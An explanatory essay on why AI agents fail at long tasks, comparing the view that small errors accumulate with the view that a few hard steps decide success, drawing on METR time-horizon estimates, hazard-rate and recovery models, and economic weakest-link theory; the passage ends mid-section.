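# Why AI agents fail at long tasks: accumulated small errors or a few hard steps

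## How task length is measured and the two explanations of failure on long tasks

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act. It can run a command, look at the result and choose the next command, repeating this until it submits its work, gives up or runs out of budget. Agents succeed less often at tasks that take people longer. This pattern has held from GPT-2, a 2019 model that could manage tasks that take people about two seconds, to the agents of late 2026, which can manage tasks that take people several days.

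Researchers disagree about why AI agents fail at long tasks. One explanation is that each step carries a small chance of an error that ruins the whole task, and longer tasks have more steps. The other is that the agent handles most steps easily but fails at one or a few that it cannot do. Both are claims about task length, so it helps to know first what "length" means in this research and how good the measurements are.

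### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of the evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research nonprofit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes METR's method.

The team assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled professionals with about five years of experience as they did them. It used more than 800 of these timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. A task's length, or human completion time, is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, which limits the effect of one very slow person (the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours). For 21 tasks without timings, the team used researchers' estimates.

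Agents then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, and the team counted every attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, they set the pass mark at roughly what people achieved.

The last step is a curve. For each agent, the team fitted a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of human completion time:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

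Here *t* is the time a human takes to complete a task, and the fit finds *h* and *β* for each agent. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is one half, so *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve also gives other horizons, and Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon one-fifth as long would succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person 24 minutes, a little over a third of four-hour tasks and a little under a quarter of eight-hour tasks.

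An agent's success curve plots its success rate against task length. The curve averages over many different tasks, so a height of 50% at two hours could mean either that the agent has a 50% chance of passing each two-hour task, or that it always passes half of them and never passes the rest.

METR has since enlarged the suite. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks in the version METR used for its estimates up to May 2026, typically with about four human attempts each. For 29% of the tasks, the timings were missing or unusable, so METR used an expert's estimate instead. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on the larger suite, most of the new estimates fell within the error ranges of the old ones.

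### Longer tasks are also harder tasks

The shortest tasks in the 2025 paper are close to trivial. In one, which takes a person three seconds, the agent must choose which of four files is a shell script: "run.sh", "run.txt", "run.py" or "run.md". One of the longest tasks takes a person eight hours. The agent must speed up a Python tool that tests trading strategies on past data, with a target of thirty times faster, by writing custom code for a graphics processor. Everything the tool did before must still work.

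The eight-hour task has more steps than the three-second question, and it is also harder, in that many people who could answer the question could not do the task in any amount of time. So when an agent passes one and fails the other, the result alone can't separate the effect of more steps from that of harder steps. The dispute stems from this problem, which arises because long tasks that are easy throughout are rare in professional work.

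David Rein, a co-author of METR's 2025 paper, discussed this problem on episode 47 of the podcast AXRP. Rein said the aim was to factor out expertise by timing people who already have it. One intuition is that what remains is the number of actions a task requires, but Rein said this idea was hard to define precisely. The host, Daniel Filan, had pointed out that multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation may take the same couple of minutes for people who can do them, yet far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein also described a task in the suite that asks for a collision (two inputs that give the same output) in a modified version of MD5, an old hashing algorithm. The solver has to know which published attacks apply and how to adapt them. Rein thought this task depended more on expertise than on serial actions, so even within METR's suite an hour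 of human time does not correspond to a fixed number of steps.

The same proportional increase in human time also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI systems from the systems' own results, then compared that with human time. Difficulty hardly rises between two and thirty minutes but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Tasks of equal length also differ a lot in difficulty. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's results, adds that the difficult ones lower a horizon more than the easy ones raise it.

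### What a time horizon is not

A two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent runs for two hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its estimates, explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions and often write in one go what a person would write in several passes.

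Thomas Kwa, the 2025 paper's lead author, clarified in a note for METR that the horizon is the amount of serial human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, not how long an agent can work alone. An agent could run unattended for a week and achieve nothing, and this would not lengthen its horizon.

The time horizon also depends on the kind of task. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. Kwa reports similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, where poor perception limits the agents. The human times come from people new to the material, so an "eight-hour task" is one that takes a capable newcomer to the project eight hours. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some routine fixes to METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the engineers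 who maintained it, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times better.

A 50% success rate is low for most purposes. The 99% horizon would be useful too, especially since the two explanations can lead to different predictions about very high reliability. Kwa thinks nobody can estimate it with present benchmarks, because that would take around 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with well under 1% of them broken or wrongly scored.

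### How far current agents reach

The horizons of leading models have grown so fast that they are now hard to measure. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. Only 19 software tasks in the set had an estimated length of more than eight hours, and many of those lengths were guesses. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least some of the time and four of them reliably. Solving a few more or fewer of these long tasks can change the estimated horizon by many hours.

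In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing task suite. METR responded in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and some open-ended tasks that call for judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The headline figure for recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is now about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). However, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so this figure is based on less timing of actual people than the two-hour figure from 2025.

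*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included, which widened the error ranges on horizons by only 14%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, made the horizons 28 to 47% longer, because a failure after six hours suggests that the task takes more than six hours. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth trend barely changed in any version. These results are moderately reassuring for the question of why agents fail, since a uniform timing error would not change the shape of a success curve. An error that mainly affected long tasks would change the shape, and those tasks have the least timing data.

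### Why not just work twice?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, asks why an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't do a sixteen-hour task by working twice as long. An engineer who works well on Monday can usually work well on Tuesday, and we don't expect the second day to require a cleverer engineer.

METR counts work as one long task only if its parts depend on each other. Two unrelated eight-hour jobs are not a sixteen-hour task, and a thousand one-hour mathematics problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. In a sixteen-hour task, then, the second eight hours build on the work of the first eight, including any mistakes.

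On the step-counting view, an agent doing a task twice as long runs the same risk twice. Someone copying a long column of figures by hand before adding them up could slip on any line, even though each is easy. One wrong digit spoils the total, and a column twice as long gives twice as many chances for a slip. Similarly, an agent that speeds up the trading tool makes hundreds of small edits and checks, and eventually one of them breaks something without the agent noticing. An agent that "can do an eight-hour task" succeeds at it half the time, so on this view it would get through both halves of a sixteen-hour task one time in four. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) gives the simplest form of the view, in which the agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need to do the task.

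On the hardest-subtask view, which some writers call the weakest-link view, the second eight hours may contain something the first did not. A subtask, or step, is a part of a task that has to go well for the whole to succeed. A hard step for a given agent is one at which it fails far more often than at the others. On this view, agents fail more often at longer tasks because those tasks are more likely to include a hard step. In the trading tool, the hard step might be finding a way to split the calculation so that a graphics processor can do its parts at the same time. An agent that never finds one will miss the target however carefully it writes the rest of the code.

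Both explanations predict that success rates fall as tasks get longer, so observing such a fall doesn't show which one is right. A second attempt at the same task distinguishes them more easily. An agent that failed through accumulated small errors may well succeed when it starts again, while one that failed at a hard step will face the same step.

Researchers can compare the two explanations using the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next unit of task length given no failure so far. The unit is an hour or minute of the time a human would take to complete the task, not of the agent's running time. The rate is constant if an agent that has completed eight hours' worth of work is as likely to fail in the ninth hour as it was in the first, and falling if it is less likely to. Ord has since concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the rate probably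 falls. A METR score records whether an attempt succeeded but not when it went wrong, so researchers infer hazard rates by comparing tasks of different lengths. A falling rate could therefore reflect either what happens within a run or differences between the short and long tasks.

An agent can also correct its mistakes. If it runs its tests, it may find and repair the edit that broke the tool. Recovery means succeeding despite an earlier mistake in the same run. It matters most to the step-counting view, where failure depends on the chance of an error that the agent never corrects. That chance can be far smaller than the chance of making an error. Recovery helps less at a hard step, where the agent may know that something is wrong but not how to fix it.

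Most writers on the subject think both small errors and hard steps contribute to failure. Kwa and colleagues, for instance, attribute the growth of horizons partly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, which fits the accumulated-error explanation. They also credit better logical reasoning and tool use, which can make a previously impossible step routine. Writers still disagree about how many of the failures at a given task length would disappear if the agent stopped making small errors, and how many would remain because it still could not complete a hard step.

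## The view that small errors accumulate over many steps

The step-counting view starts from a short calculation. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the agent must get through all of them, and at each one it has the same small chance *h* of an error that ruins the task. (In METR's formula, *h* stood for the horizon. From here on it is this chance of failure.) The agent gets through a single step with probability 1 − *h*. If an error at one step makes errors at the others neither more nor less likely, the probabilities multiply:

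$$P(\text{success}) = (1-h)^n$$

Setting this to one half and solving for *n* gives the number of steps at which the agent succeeds half the time:

$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-h)} \approx \frac{0.693}{h}$$

The number 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, and the approximation works because ln(1 − *h*) is very close to −*h* when *h* is small. Someone who miscopies one figure in a hundred will therefore make at least one error in a column of 69 figures about half the time.

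| Success rate at each step | Steps at which the agent succeeds half the time | Success rate on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 34 | 13% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |

Raising an agent's accuracy per step from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors, so it doubles the length of task the agent can do, even though the improvement looks trivial on a test of single steps. Going from 99% to 99.9% multiplies that length by ten.

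The view's main attraction is that it can explain how horizons grew from seconds to days without assuming any sudden new ability. If each generation of models makes half as many fatal errors per step as the one before, horizons double with each generation.

### LeCun's argument about generated text

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, applied the same formula to language models before agents could do long tasks. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. His Harvard lecture slides, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), give each token a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, so an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. He concluded that these models were "doomed" and that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

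Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that with an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of a correct answer falls to one half after about 70 tokens, or a few sentences. At 0.1%, it takes about 700 tokens. Agents now complete tasks that take people days, and they write far more than 700 tokens along the way. By the same formula, an agent that writes a million tokens and succeeds half the time would have a fatal error rate of about one token in 1.4 million. It seems more likely that most bad tokens do little harm, or that the model corrects them later.

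In a passage included in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, LeCun acknowledges that the independence of errors is "a very strong assumption". An early reply in the forum discussion *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* argued that a model reasoning in writing can put down a wrong answer and then revise it, so the chance of ending up wrong can fall as the text gets longer.

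Brown University (2026) reported from a talk that LeCun still sees language models as essentially a dead end. However, he now gives reasons other than compounding errors. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss three limitations: the difficulty of predicting noisy physical data, the lack of a model of the world to plan with, and the cost of training on an endless range of questions.

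### Ord's half-life

Ord's 2025 essay applies the idea to whole tasks, with a constant risk per minute of human completion time, so nobody has to count tokens or steps. The success rate on a task of length *t* is then

$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t} = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

where λ is the hazard rate and *T*₅₀ = 0.693/λ is the 50% time horizon. Radioactive atoms decay according to the same equation, so the agent's horizon is its half-life. An atom that has lasted a thousand years is no more likely to decay tomorrow than it ever was, and Ord thought this would be a surprising property for something that reasons.

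In the model, a task's chance of success depends only on its total length, so real tasks don't have to divide into equal steps. A 60-minute task has the same chance of success whether it consists of six ten-minute subtasks or of one 20-minute subtask and forty one-minute ones.

Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks would succeed at 81% of two-hour tasks and 66% of four-hour tasks. The horizon shrinks when a user demands more reliability. At success rate *p*, it is ln *p* / ln 0.5 times the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is about a third (0.32) of the 50% horizon, since three stretches of work at 80% each give 51% overall. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about a seventieth, and the 99.9% horizon about a seven-hundredth.

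At these ratios, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would have a 90% horizon of 18 minutes, a 99% horizon of under two minutes and a 99.9% horizon of about ten seconds. Ord calculates that if horizons double every seven months, agents would reach 99% reliability at a given task length about four years after agents first reached 50%, and each further nine (99.9%, then 99.99%) would take about two more years. If horizons double faster, these delays shrink in proportion.

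### How well the half-life fits METR's results

Ord compared the predicted ratio with METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study at the time. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes and its 80% horizon was 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. With a constant hazard, the ratio would be 0.32 and the 80% horizon would be 19 minutes. Ord judged the estimates close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data.

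Ord also drew exponential curves over METR's success rates for six agents. Overall, they fitted about as well as METR's logistic curves, better for some agents and worse for others. The exponential has only one adjustable number and METR's curve has two, so Ord thought the exponential was the more likely explanation before looking at any data. But Ord called the evidence only suggestive and said somebody should compare the curves with a formal statistical test.

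Later estimates fit less well. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes METR's estimates for GPT-5 of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.18. A constant hazard would have given an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. The four-to-six-fold gap that Kwa and colleagues found between the two horizons also exceeds the predicted factor of about three. These misses are all in the same direction, whereas random noise should produce misses in both. Agents fail more short tasks than a constant hazard would predict from their results on long ones, and Ord has since accepted that the hazard rate probably falls with task length.

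A defender of the half-life can answer, drawing on a footnote to Ord's essay, that some tasks may be riskier per minute than others. The average success rate would then fall more slowly at long lengths than any exponential, because agents' remaining successes would be mostly on the safer tasks. The hazard could then be constant within every task even though it appears to fall across the whole suite.

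People's success rates also don't follow an exponential curve. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard would put them at about 6% by 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes. But the data combine people of different skill levels, which alone could flatten the curve.

The half-life model offers a simple explanation for METR's finding that the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. If the hazard rate halves every seven months, the horizon at any success rate doubles every seven months.

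In the version of the essay on the website of Forethought, a research organisation, Ord goes further and wrongly claims that cutting the hazard by some factor at every length multiplies all horizons by that factor even if the hazard isn't constant. If accumulated risk grew with the square root of task length, for instance, halving the hazard everywhere would make every horizon four times longer. Equal doubling times do show that the success curve kept its shape as it moved towards longer tasks. A hazard that is constant within each task but shrinks with newer models would produce this, but so could other processes, so the finding is only weak evidence for the step-counting view.

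### Errors that depend on one another

Miranda lists three assumptions behind the product formula: the chance of error is the same at every step, errors are independent, and the system never recovers from an error. Of the three, researchers have tested independence most directly, by measuring success on single steps and then on chains of steps.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on subtasks in simulated web services, such as renewing an expired login or repairing a rejected request. The models attempted 241 of these subtasks individually and also worked through chains of up to 20. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the individual subtasks. Raising that rate to the 20th power predicts a pass rate of about 35% on the longest chains, but the model passed 72.7%. For all the models together, the prediction was 41.4% and the result was 74.4%, excluding two services whose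 20-subtask chains no model passed.

Part of this gap comes from the grading. A chain's grader checks only the last subtask and the earlier results that later work depends on, so an agent can skip some subtasks and still pass. Successful runs on the 20-subtask chains typically made just 14 calls to the simulated service. These chains therefore required fewer than 20 steps, and the formula would have predicted more successes with the correct *n*.

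Wan and colleagues think real dependence explains the remainder, since a model that handles the early parts of a service tends to handle the later parts too. The failures were not spread evenly. In 77% of the failed runs on the longest chains, again excluding those two services, the agent did all the required work correctly and then reported the result wrongly. Nearly all of these failures came from two of the nine remaining services. This looks more like agents going wrong in a few particular places than a steady risk at every step.

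Dependence between steps can also make long tasks harder than the formula predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that repeated a simple operation many times. They were almost perfect up to a certain length, but beyond it their success rate dropped to zero faster than any exponential. The study attributes this drop to earlier steps affecting the error rate at later ones.

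*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) collects similar findings from agents. In one set of repeated runs, an agent that had just made an unusual tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to make another. In another, GPT-4's edits to code eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Some of this may be because hard tasks cause both the first error and the next. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting wrong answers into a model's record of its own work, and these errors made its later answers less accurate.

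Dependent errors don't refute the step-counting view altogether. Wang and colleagues give a more general formula that holds whether or not errors are independent:

$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-\lambda_t)$$

Here λₜ is the chance of a fatal failure at step *t*, given none before it. A defender of this view can let λₜ vary from step to step and still hold that risk accumulates. But a formula with a separate free parameter for every step can fit any success curve. The half-life, the squaring rule and the fixed ratios between horizons all came from assuming that λₜ is the same at every step.

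### Steps of unequal difficulty

The view largely holds even when some steps are riskier than others. When the risk at every step is small, the chance of success depends almost entirely on the sum of the risks. A 69-step task has close to a 50% chance of success whether each step carries a 1% risk or half of them carry 0.5% and half 1.5%. As long as longer tasks contain the same mix of steps, doubling the length still squares the chance of success.

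The rule that doubling a task's length squares its success rate stops working when one step accounts for most of the risk. If an agent fails 0.1% of the time at each of 100 steps and half the time at one other step, it completes the task 45% of the time. Doubling the number of easy steps lowers this only to 41%, whereas the squaring rule would predict 20%. Making the hard step as reliable as the others would raise it to 90%. Small errors still accumulate here, but they cause few of the failures.

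Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, used unequal steps to answer LeCun. They argue that only 5 to 10% of tokens depend on distant parts of the text, such as factual claims and logical connectives. They call these key tokens and give them their own error rate:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Here *k* is the number of key tokens. The error rate for the rest, *e*non, shrinks towards zero as the model gets more context. A 10,000-token answer with 20 key tokens would be correct 82% of the time if each key token had a 1% error rate and the other tokens had no errors. If every token had a 1% error rate, the answer would almost never be correct.

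For long answers, the prediction depends on how fast *k* grows. If *k* grows in proportion to *n*, the success rate still falls exponentially, but more slowly. If *k* grows with the square root of *n*, the success rate falls more gradually, and if *k* stops growing, extra length adds no risk. Arbuzov and colleagues call their formula a synthesis of other people's findings, and nobody has measured *k* and the two error rates together on one benchmark. So the formula shows that LeCun's conclusion doesn't follow from the existence of errors, but researchers can't yet use it to predict how fast real agents' success rates should fall.

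### What recovery does to the hazard

In 2025 Ord took the exponential fit as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. But a step-counting model can include recovery. Suppose the agent makes an error at a given step with probability *h*, and afterwards notices and repairs it with probability *r*. Only the unrepaired errors are fatal, so the effective hazard is

$$h_{\text{eff}} = h(1-r)$$

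and the 50% horizon is about 0.693 / *h*(1 − *r*) steps. With a 1% error rate, an agent that never recovers has a horizon of 69 steps. Repairing half of its errors brings this to about 139 steps, and repairing 90% brings it to 693, as if the agent had made a tenth as many errors in the first place. Going from 90% to 95% doubles the horizon again. The success curve remains exponential throughout, so an exponential curve is compatible with a great deal of recovery.

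This simple version ignores the time an error can go unnoticed. Wang and colleagues include this delay in a model with three states: clean, contaminated and failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of repair at each step, about 60% survive. The effective-hazard formula gives nearly the same answer, 61%. Repair is five times as likely as permanent failure, so the agent repairs five errors in six, and the effective hazard is one-sixth of 3%, or 0.5% per step.

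Agents now recover from errors often enough for this to matter. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) classifies the successful runs of four versions of an agent that works through a computer's command line. In 39 to 44% of those runs, the agent made an error, noticed it and fixed it. Without recovery, these runs would have failed. The figures exclude failed runs, so they don't give a value for *r*.

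An agent's chance of repairing a mistake also depends on whether anything reveals it. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark set in a simulated world where agents must survive and build, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, though often after much trial and error. They did worse at steps that nothing prompted them to take. An agent could take hundreds of actions to gather and place building pieces, with a counter showing its progress, and then overlook a small final step that had no counter.

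A few silent errors can therefore cause more failures than many visible ones. Suppose an agent makes visible errors at 0.9% of steps and repairs 95% of them, and makes silent errors at 0.1% of steps and repairs none. Silent errors are then a tenth of all its errors but cause more than two-thirds of its failures. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) similarly attributes failure on long tasks less to frequent errors than to a first error that the agent doesn't notice.

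Better models do not necessarily have a higher *r*, either. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a comparison of older models that tried to correct their own answers without outside feedback. GPT-3.5 got 66% of answers right at first and corrected 26.8% of its errors. The strongest model got 94% right and corrected only 16.7% of its errors, perhaps because they were harder ones. If neither model changed any correct answers to wrong ones, the strongest model still ended with fewer wrong answers, about 5% compared with about 25% for GPT-3.5, because it made so many fewer errors at first.

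### Human time is not a count of agent steps

Ord's model measures task length in human minutes, but the agent makes errors in its own steps, and the number of steps need not be proportional to human time. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task that needs twenty operations into a run of eighty, so a run may be long because the agent has already been failing. They also cite Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, where runs exceed 20 million tokens even though the individual decisions are simple.

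Horizons also differ between kinds of work. Kwa estimates a 40- to 100-fold gap between software engineering and operating a computer by sight, so no single half-life per agent can fit both.

A defender can reply that the formula doesn't require task length to be measured in human minutes, or the hazard rate to be the same for all kinds of work. Operating a computer by sight may take an agent more steps for each minute of human time, and each step may be more likely to go wrong. Four times as many steps, each with ten times the risk, would shorten the horizon by a factor of 40. Ord claimed only that the half-life model fitted METR's tasks, and left open whether it fits other kinds of work.

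This reply is reasonable, but it makes the view harder to test. Someone has to measure the number of steps and the risk at each one before looking at the success rate on long tasks. Otherwise, a defender could choose values to fit any result. Wan and colleagues did roughly this for web services, and their prediction was too low, though partly because of their grading. Puzzles in which every step is known allow a cleaner test. If a click is ten times as risky for an agent as a typed command, the number of steps can't explain why.

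## The view that one or a few hard steps decide the outcome

On the hardest-subtask view, whether an agent completes a task depends on whether it can do the hardest step. An agent that can't find the right button on a screen will fail every task that needs that button, whether the task takes a person one minute or ten hours. Working more carefully wouldn't help, and shortening the task would help only if it removed the need for the button.

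### The threshold model

In the simplest version, every subtask has a difficulty *d*, and the agent has an ability *a* on the same scale. The agent completes a subtask if its ability exceeds the difficulty, and fails otherwise. Success on a task with *n* subtasks then depends only on the hardest of them:

$$\text{success if and only if}\quad a > \max(d_1, d_2, \dots, d_n)$$

Suppose that speeding up the trading tool in METR's suite takes a hundred edits and checks with difficulties between 1 and 4, plus one subtask of difficulty 8, splitting the calculation up for the graphics processor. Agents with abilities 5 and 7 both fail at the hard subtask, while an agent with ability 9 succeeds every time. Removing half of the routine edits would not change any of these results.

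Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, compare this kind of ability to a high jumper's. If an athlete clears every bar up to two metres and reliably fails above that, we can predict that they will fail at three metres. Knowing that the athlete cleared 85% of past attempts is much less useful, because that figure depends on how high the bars were.

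A single scale is a simplification, since a task may require several abilities and the agent needs enough of each. Prunty and colleagues point out that employers can take basic abilities for granted in adult applicants but not in AI systems, whose abilities are "jagged". A model may know far more facts than any person and still be unreliable at interpreting a cluttered visual scene. So a step that people find trivial can be a hard step for an agent. This would explain why horizons are much shorter for operating a computer by sight.

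To test this explanation, researchers have to rate the difficulty of steps before the agent attempts them, because any step can be called hard after the agent fails at it. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural sciences. The researchers then tested 15 models. A simple statistical model used the ratings to predict which questions each model would get right, and on unfamiliar benchmarks its predictions were more accurate than those of methods that used the text of the questions. Difficulty rated in advance therefore predicts failure, at least on exam-style questions. Agents' work is less like an exam, and the researchers acknowledge that few of their questions required interaction or adaptive decisions.

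### Chains, O-rings and the weakest link

The comparison with a chain has a precise form in engineering. Weibull (1951), in *A Statistical Distribution Function of Wide Applicability*, considers a load that breaks a single link with probability *P*. A chain fails if any of its links fails, so a chain of *n* links fails with a probability *P*ₙ given by

$$1-P_n = (1-P)^n$$

Longer chains are weaker because they have more links that could be flawed. Weibull applied the same reasoning to solid materials, where a larger piece has more places for a flaw. He also proposed the distribution now named after him, which researchers use to model hazard rates that change with length.

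The step-counting view uses the same formula. At a load that breaks one link in a hundred, half of all 69-link chains break, just as an agent with a 1% error rate per step fails half of all 69-step tasks. But the 50% can mean different things. If each link's strength is fixed before the chain is loaded, any particular chain is certain either to hold or to break, and 50% is the share of chains that break. On the step-counting view, each task has a 50% chance of failure, so an agent that fails a task today might pass it tomorrow. Because the formula is the same, an exponential success curve is no evidence for one view over the other. METR's data support hard steps scattered at random through tasks as much as they support Ord's half-life.

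Economists have their own version. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, takes its name from the rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, and it exploded because cold weather made the seals malfunction. Kremer models production as a series of tasks and multiplies together the quality of the work on each:

$$\text{expected output} \;\propto\; q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

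A quality of 0.95 could mean that a worker has a 95% chance of doing the task perfectly and a 5% chance of making the product worthless. Workers make mistakes independently of each other. Two mediocre workers can't replace one good one.

Kremer's theory is named after the O-ring, the one part that failed on Challenger, but in his formula every worker affects the outcome. If each worker does their task correctly 95% of the time, a product that needs 20 workers comes out right 36% of the time, and one that needs 40 comes out right 13% of the time. If only the worst worker mattered, both figures would be 95%. The theory is therefore closer to the step-counting view than its name suggests.

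Jones (2007), in *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development*, uses a formula that runs from an ordinary average to a true minimum. For *n* activities with performance *z*, it is

$$Y = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The lower the value of ρ, the more the weak activities count. Take nine activities at 0.9 and one at 0.1:

| ρ | Kind of average | Result |
|---|---|---|
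| 1 | Ordinary (arithmetic) mean | 0.82 |
| 0 (as a limit) | Geometric mean, the *n*th root of Kremer's product | 0.72 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.50 |
| −∞ (as a limit) | Minimum | 0.10 |

An evaluation that averages over abilities can give a high score to an AI system that lacks an ability the job requires. Prunty and colleagues weight each ability by its importance to a job, and they acknowledge that the resulting score doesn't test whether a system clears any threshold. This is one reason they recommend a trial before deployment.

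Jones notes that fixing one problem often achieves little while others remain, but that removing the last bottleneck can have a large effect. If an AI agent's success at a task depends only on its weakest step, the agent might improve for several generations without passing the task, then pass it reliably once it can do the last hard step.

### Sourbut's pool of subtasks

Sourbut (2026), in *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?*, connects the threshold model, which describes one task, to a success curve, which covers many. The paper imagines a large pool of subtasks that might come up in a field such as software engineering. Each task is a roughly random draw from the pool, and longer tasks draw more subtasks, so human completion time roughly measures how many demanding subtasks a task requires. The hazard rate per subtask is the share of the pool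 that the agent can't yet do.

Suppose that 2% of the pool is out of an agent's reach and that a task draws 50 subtasks. On average, one of the 50 will be out of reach, but some tasks will have none and others several. The chance of having none is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

Out of 100 such tasks, the agent would pass the same 36 or so on every attempt and always fail the rest. About 37 of the tasks would contain exactly one impossible subtask, and the remaining failures would contain two or more. An agent with a 2% chance of a fatal error at every step would also succeed about 36% of the time, but its chance of success would be the same on every task. The two agents would have identical success curves, but repeated attempts at the same tasks would show the difference between them.

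The pool account also makes its own predictions, because it ties the agent's chance of success to how many *different* things a task requires. Sourbut notes that long tasks may be more repetitive than short ones. If the 50 subtasks were of only 20 kinds, the agent's chance of success would rise from 36% to 67%, because repeating something it can do adds no risk. By the same reasoning, the person copying a long column of figures would make no slips after copying the first line correctly.

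Long tasks may also offer more ways around an obstacle. If every subtask had two possible methods that each failed independently 2% of the time, both would fail only 0.04% of the time, and the agent would pass 98% of 50-subtask tasks. Sourbut thinks both effects could make long tasks somewhat easier than the simple calculation implies. But planning the order of the subtasks may be harder in a long task.

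Sourbut's model treats retrying and fixing earlier mistakes as part of being able to do a subtask, so it doesn't represent recovery separately. It therefore assumes that the agent will deal with most of the small errors that the step-counting view is about. That may be reasonable for visible errors such as a failed test, but it is less reasonable for silent ones, which can ruin a task even when the agent knows how to do every subtask.

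### A steady supply of hard steps, or just one

In Sourbut's model, hard steps occur at a steady rate, so a task twice as long has twice as many on average. In another version of the hardest-subtask view, each task has a single hard step, whose difficulty need not depend on the task's length. For example, a proof might need one new idea followed by pages of routine algebra. METR's hash-collision task is similar if choosing and adapting the right published attack is the hard part and the rest is ordinary programming.

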